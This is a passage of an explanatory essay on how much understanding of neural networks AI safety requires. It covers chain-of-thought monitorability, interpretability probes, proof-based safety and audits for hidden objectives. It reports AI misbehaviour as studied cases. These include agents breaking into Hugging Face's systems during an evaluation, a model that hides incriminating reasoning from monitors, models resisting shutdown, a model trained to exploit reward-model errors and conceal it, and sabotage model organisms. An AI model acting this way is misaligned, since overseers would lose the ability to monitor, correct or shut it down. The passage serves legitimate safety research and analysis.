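The same problem arises in software. Suppose someone wants a sorting program and asks only for a proof that its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

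Sorting can be specified precisely in two lines, but nobody has a precise specification for recognising a dog in a photograph. Engineers can sometimes prove that changing a few pixels won't change a classifier's answer, but not that the answer is right, because nobody can define "dog" in terms of pixels. Good translations and sensible medical advice are just as hard to define.

People can still check some of these products without a formal definition. Scientists checked the asteroid trails that a neural network found in Hubble images, and forecasters can compare a prediction with the next day's weather. But these checks cover individual outputs, often after the fact, whereas one proof can cover every possible input.

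### Reasoning written as text

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning in plain language before they answer. This chain of thought can make the model more readable if it reflects the real calculation. There is some reason to expect that it does, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence for each token. A longer calculation has to go through the text, which the model reads back as it continues. On an easy question, however, the model may reach an answer before writing anything, and the text may then only justify that answer.

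Experiments have found that a language model's written reasoning can be useful, but it can also mislead by leaving out something that affected the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option in new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic found in 2025 that later models, trained to reason at length, also often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers.

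A model's chain of thought can still reveal a lot about long tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

Even a complete and accurate chain of thought explains only part of the calculation. It lists the steps, but nobody can read how the network chooses each one, as with the moves in AlphaGo's search.

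Chains of thought may also become less informative as models improve. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called monitoring them valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect unwanted behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that it was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

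OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This result is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on the model's written reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

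Keeping the reasoning readable can also require more computation. Astra partly uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before producing any text, so some of the reasoning is never written down. Kahn reports that in studies, looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those figures hold for large models, developers that avoid the technique would need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance.

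Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible, and he expects monitoring to become harder for other reasons. The studies of looping therefore don't measure what OpenAI gave up or show how much of Astra's fall in monitorability came from its design. Reading the text also takes compute. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

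### When an opaque part seems unavoidable

No theorem identifies the tasks that need an opaque component. As an inference from the evidence so far, a competitive system seems to need one while it is running if all of these conditions hold:

- The inputs are raw, such as pixels, sound or free text, and nobody has turned them into a short list of meaningful features.
- The answer depends on many weak cues at once, and the data are clean enough for a more complex model to have a measurable advantage.
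- A slower readable calculation, such as a deeper search, can't replace the network's judgement in the time available.

Recognising objects in photographs and holding a conversation on any subject both meet all three conditions. Predicting loan defaults usually meets neither of the first two. Chess is a less obvious case because its positions are simple to describe, but nobody has found a readable evaluation as fast and accurate as Stockfish's network.

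Some tasks need a network only once. After Lean has accepted a proof, mathematicians can use the theorem without the model that found it, and Google's data centres can run a scheduling rule without the language model that generated it. A chatbot has to keep running its network because it must produce a new answer for every user.

These conditions describe only what people have built so far. For example, if a system like AlphaEvolve found a readable chess evaluation that matched the network, chess would no longer count as a task that needs an opaque part.

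## How much understanding safety requires

A chatbot still has to run on a neural network because nobody can yet turn that network into readable code. Whether the chatbot can be made safe therefore depends partly on how much people need to understand about the network. The strictest proposals require a mathematical proof that a system will not cause harm, while the least strict require only that it do well in careful tests, even if nobody knows how it works.

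### Proof before use

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only proof can protect people from an AI more intelligent than they are, because even such an AI can't do what is provably impossible. They propose that AI discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary code, and attach a proof that the code meets a specification set by people. Powerful chips, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous equipment would run only code with such a proof.

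Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect this to reduce performance. They think neural networks have an advantage only during learning, because training can improve every weight a little at a time. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. But someone must first extract the algorithm from the network, and the methods that can do so reliably work on networks that perform simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers or sorting short lists. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need roughly human intelligence before it can write out all its own knowledge as code, and that by then it might be too late. They hope a separate AI could extract the knowledge instead.

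Proofs about software also take a lot of work. The developers of seL4, the core of a small operating system, spent about 20 person-years proving that its roughly 10,000 lines of code were correct. At that rate, ten million lines would take 20,000 person-years. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to speed up such proofs enormously, and the machine-checked proofs that OpenAI published in 2026 support that part of their forecast.

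Faster proofs don't help people decide what to prove. The requirement that nobody can access a computer without a valid password is fairly easy to state formally, and Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems like this. They leave open how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". A proof about the physical world also relies on assumptions about physics and the system's surroundings. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. He doubted that anyone could prove a system would keep its original goal, except for an imaginary design that would need far too much computation to build.

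The argument that nothing less than proof is enough also has a gap, because a system can be safe even if nobody could ever write down the proof. The argument is that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI might find. But this is true only if proofs can be any length. A memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, and the only proof might have to check them one by one.

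### Restricting how developers build a system

In the August 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that engineers secure a complex system by restricting how they build it, and that trying to secure an arbitrary program afterwards usually fails. The participant's example was the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about taking any positive whole number and repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

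A child can follow this program, and computers have confirmed that it reaches 1 from every starting number up to at least 10²⁰, but nobody has proved that it always does. So even when a program is simulatable, there can be a simple claim about it that nobody has managed to prove. A network trained without restrictions might contain many such calculations, and the participant wanted methods that never produce them.

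The difficulty is finding restrictions that still allow a competitive system. *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes between building readable agents out of opaque parts, making networks easier to interpret, and moving to a new, more transparent paradigm of AI. Nobody has a new-paradigm system that is competitive on general language tasks. Even a less drastic restriction, training networks with very few connections, takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

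Some people think developers should accept such drawbacks. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that at least some parts of a powerful system's design will depend on a theory of cognition that has to work on the first high-stakes attempt. Engineers normally improve their theories by studying failures, which would be impossible if a failure killed everyone.

### Readable goals and unreadable knowledge

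Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought most people would accept an unreadable model of the world if they could be confident about the system's goals. A superhuman system would know many things that people don't understand, but its goals could still be simple. The participant hoped to find a network that resembled AIXI, a theoretical agent with one part that predicts what will happen and another that receives a reward. Researchers could then replace the learned goals with readable ones without changing what the system knows.

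This division already works in chess. Nobody can read Stockfish's evaluation, but we know its goal is to win, because the rules define winning exactly. But a goal such as "keep people healthy" depends on the system's concepts of "people" and "healthy", which are part of its unreadable knowledge. If the system counts any patient who reports no pain as healthy, it might sedate everyone.

People would therefore have to understand the part of the knowledge that the goals refer to. That part could be much smaller than the whole, since a goal about health may not involve the colour of tyres. But training doesn't necessarily separate goals from knowledge, and nobody has found a complete set of goals in a large language model.

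### Looking for particular dangers

Finding signs of one particular danger, such as deception or a request for help with a weapon, requires less understanding. A common tool is the probe, which multiplies each number in a network's internal activity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording got past the model's usual refusals, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of his July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Probes are also cheap enough to run on every request, whereas having a language model check each one might cost 100 times as much.

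Even a very accurate probe produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misjudges 0.1% of harmful and harmless requests alike. Out of a million requests, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A slower check would then have to separate the two.

Showing that a danger is absent is much harder. Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other method, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Even if researchers understood 90% of what a model does, the deception could be in the other 10%. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of those cases will get past all three. If they all miss the same cases, 10% will still get through.

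Partial understanding can also mislead researchers about what they have changed. Nanda gives the example of researchers who edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seems to have added a very strong signal for Rome and left the original fact in place. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could also answer "Rome". The same mistake would be dangerous if developers thought they had deleted a model's knowledge of biological weapons but had only suppressed it, because users who have the weights can often restore it.

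The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on methods that might also detect dangers nobody has listed in advance. One optional part of its programme is a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". For example, the tool could raise an alarm if a model that usually fixes faulty software passed a test through an unusual internal process. Reviewers wouldn't have to understand either the usual process or the unusual one completely. ARC says its research would make this tool possible if several other parts of the programme worked.

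### Testing without understanding

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often manages without this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to treat bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Plausible theories about the body have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be harmful. London would therefore judge a diagnostic system mainly by whether careful tests show that it is accurate and reliable for a specific use.

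This argument is strongest when the tests resemble how people will use the system. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on old hospital records. A trial could have revealed its mistake about asthma, but only by withholding treatment from some patients who needed it.

Rare failures need very large tests. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

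3 / n

To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, all drawn from the conditions of real use.

Some of those conditions may be impossible to reproduce. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan (2020) gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knew. A network could behave well until it saw the correct factors and then do something else, and testers could not have triggered this behaviour without the factors. Wiblin also cites research by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which Claude could detect when someone was evaluating it, which a drug in a trial can't do.

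Developers could instead start with weak systems and fix the problems they find before making the systems more powerful. Filan objects that each more powerful system still has to be used for a first time, and that serious problems might appear suddenly around human-level intelligence. The objection matters most for systems that could do irreversible damage. A hospital can switch off a faulty diagnostic tool, so London's standard may be enough there but too weak for a system that controls critical infrastructure.

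### A hundred times the cost

Filan wanted developers, before releasing a network, to understand it well enough to tell whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. His main critic in the comments was Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote a newsletter about AI alignment. Shah agreed that the research was useful but thought that complete understanding would take too many resources.

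His argument starts from the best case, in which a network twice as large takes twice as much work to understand. If training costs also double, then

cost of understanding / cost of training

stays the same however large the network becomes. Shah supposed that an understood system would cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. For a system that cost $100 million to train, that would mean about $10 billion, and a competitor could skip the expense. In worse cases, the parts of a larger network would interact in more ways and the ratio would grow.

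Filan accepted that a factor of 100 would probably be too expensive, but asked where it came from. Shah replied that he had made it up and that real efforts suggested a far higher number. Researchers had spent about ten person-years trying to understand one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. At $250,000 per person-year, this gives

$2,500,000 / $50 = 50,000

Shah listed several reasons why this ratio was too high. He thought that counting the original researchers' time would reduce it by at most a factor of two, and so would counting the work of trying different training settings. Counting data collection might reduce it by another factor of ten. Together, these corrections bring the ratio down to 1,250, but the classifier still wasn't fully understood.

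Filan thought later projects would be cheaper because the first one had taught researchers what to look for. He also thought training costs grow faster than network size. From a 2020 study of language models, he estimated that they grow roughly as N^1.6, where N is the number of weights. If the work of understanding grows only in proportion to N, its ratio to training costs falls as 1/N^0.6. For a network 1,000 times larger, the ratio would be about 63 times smaller, so a factor of 100 would shrink to 1.6, but a factor of 50,000 would still be about 800.

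Shah found the estimate of training costs reasonable but expected understanding to get harder faster than that. Suppose, for illustration, that people have to check every pair of parts. The work would then grow roughly as the square of the number of parts, so making the network 1,000 times larger would make the ratio about 16 times worse. The argument depends less on the invented factor of 100 than on how well a large network separates into parts that people can study independently.

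Filan compared such a network to a laptop. No engineer follows every electrical switch, but teams understand each component well enough to predict how the components work together. Shah pointed out that people developed laptops one component at a time, while a trained network is more like a laptop that fell from the sky. Building networks one understood module at a time would avoid this problem but probably make them less competitive. He suggested a compromise in which researchers train a moderately capable network, study its modules and reuse them in a more capable one.

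AI could also do much of the explaining, as it did cheaply for attention heads. But Filan wanted people to use only explanations from trusted algorithms, which excludes machine learning systems until people have understood and verified them too. This may be stricter than necessary when researchers can run an explanation and compare its behaviour with the network's, although the comparison would miss any rare behaviour that the test didn't cover.

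The overhead could be much lower if developers need to explain only some behaviours. If a dangerous behaviour depends on 1% of a network, and researchers can find that 1%, an overhead factor of 100 would fall to one. This would help most in investigating a known incident or searching for a known mechanism. But to show that a model never deceives anyone, researchers would also have to rule out deception in the other 99%.

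Shah thought a partial or small-scale explanation could be valuable. Researchers could train a small model that they expect to be deceptive, then study its workings to show that the deception isn't just an odd bug. This might persuade developers to be more careful with larger models. Researchers might also be able to test the safety of a training method by checking whether it produces the same mechanism in small networks.

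### Whether readable models help their users

A readable model may not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated Manhattan apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight, and half of each group could see the formula. The predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the way the model was presented.

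The model with two inputs added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw the formula with eight inputs were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people decide when to rely on it. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw a black box with eight inputs. People did better with a model than without one, but both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted its predictions unchanged.

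The researchers then showed people an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model counted $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and only $726,000 for the floor area, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of showing the formula on correcting the error |
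|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual apartments | worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. A warning, or making their own estimate first, drew their attention back to the strange number of bathrooms. The experiments don't rule out using readable models to find errors, since the researchers designed the trap by reading the formula and noticing that it valued bathrooms too highly. A specialist with time to inspect a model may therefore benefit much more than someone making twelve quick estimates with it.

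The participants were also members of the public, not doctors or engineers, and they used only one kind of model. More recent research on other tasks has been discouraging too. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

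People still value explanations. In 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported seven studies with about 2,500 members of the public. Participants preferred interpretable AI in many applications, and valued interpretability most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But in those same situations, they prioritized accuracy over interpretability when they had to choose.

These preferences suggest that many users would reject an interpretable program that performed noticeably worse. But they are a poor guide to how much understanding safety requires, because survey respondents can assume the stated accuracy is correct, while accuracy measured in real tests can be misleading.

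### Searching for a planted objective

Professional investigators with time and good tools might make better use of a model's internals. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test of this. Anthropic trained a model with a secret objective, which was to exploit errors in a reward model, and asked teams of researchers to find the objective. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training as human raters might. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish.

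According to chrisg777's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic first trained the model on invented articles that described 52 such errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and punished it for admitting what it was doing. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the scorer and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it, and three identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, as an ordinary customer would. Wiblin's summary attributes the teams' success to sparse autoencoders, which some of them used to find relevant features inside the model.

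The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. The successful teams also searched the training data, which contained the articles about the reward model's errors, and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. With only four teams, we can't tell whether the fourth failed because it lacked the weights, because it lacked the data, or by chance. A fairer comparison would give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

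*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a similar model to the public, so other researchers can now repeat the exercise. In a larger test in 2026, an AI investigator used different sets of tools to search 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. It did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially those that used another language model to write varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools found useful evidence on their own but didn't make the investigator more successful, apparently because it couldn't use their output well.

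So access to internals isn't yet a clear advantage, even for finding behaviour that someone has deliberately planted. Planted behaviour may be easier to find than a goal that develops by accident, because the investigators know there is something to look for and the training that creates the behaviour may leave unusually clear traces.

### What interpretability research should aim for

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for their field. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for a kind of brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct the problems they found and scan it again to check whether the corrections had worked.

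Amodei expected interpretability to become this reliable within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. So far, its researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, about 3% of the billion concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain.

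The following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that trying to explain networks through their small parts was misguided. Years of work had produced few practical results, and they thought any explanation simple enough for a person to understand would leave out most of a model that takes up terabytes. They preferred to start from large patterns of activity that correspond to something like honesty, and to measure or change those directly. Weather forecasters similarly work with temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule.

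Their objection is more convincing against complete explanations than against useful partial ones. Teams can understand large programs that no single person could hold in mind. The alternative, measuring only large patterns, can't rule out a rare exception in the details either, so it doesn't offer the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

Nanda, who researches interpretability himself, came to a similar view. He told Wiblin that he no longer expected full understanding and now thought interpretability was likely to be moderately useful. Sparse autoencoders had disappointed him in some tasks. His team had built them for the Gemma 2 family of models, using 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, but simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests.

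He also recommends trying the simplest method first. When another research group reported that models resisted being shut down, Nanda's team didn't need to examine the network to find a likely cause. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read what the models had written while reasoning, and they seemed to be treating a set of mathematics problems as work they had to finish. When he told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance disappeared.

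Later in 2025, Nanda's team proposed judging interpretability research by whether it improves results on tasks related to safety. A critic replied in 2026 that this could leave researchers doing the slow work of examining a model's internals while competing on the same measure as people who only tested its behaviour. The critic added that work that taught researchers something about the model without improving their results would tend to disappear.

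The critic's example was a method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in plain English. Its developers acknowledged that the description might include things that aren't in the activity. The method could still help find dangerous models if other tests confirmed its warnings. But people who rely on it would have a second opaque model rather than a readable account of the first. The pragmatic approach may therefore make opaque systems safer without bringing anyone closer to an interpretable program that could replace them.

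### What developers rely on in practice

Developers release powerful models without anything close to a full explanation of how they work. The system cards that describe a new model's abilities and risks mostly report how it behaves in tests. For example, OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra's monitorability came from such tests.

Anthropic also uses evidence from inside its models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers reduced the internal activity that represented the model's awareness of being in a test. Some harmful behaviour then became more common, so ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better than it was. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company said it had used interpretability methods to investigate why the model behaved in certain ways and to look for problems standard tests might miss.

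A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which goes further than a list of test results. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, mainly because audits had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals and the model didn't seem able to hide such goals from those audits. Evidence from inside the model supported this argument, but it didn't depend on anyone knowing how the whole model worked.

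Such an argument is only as reliable as the audits. In 2026 Anthropic tested its own auditing methods on three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or damaging code. Anthropic did not tell the auditors which models these were. The models misbehaved mainly when Anthropic's staff used them, but they had not been trained to hide their attempts or evade an audit. The test can therefore show that an audit is inadequate, but an audit that passes might still miss a model that tries to avoid detection.
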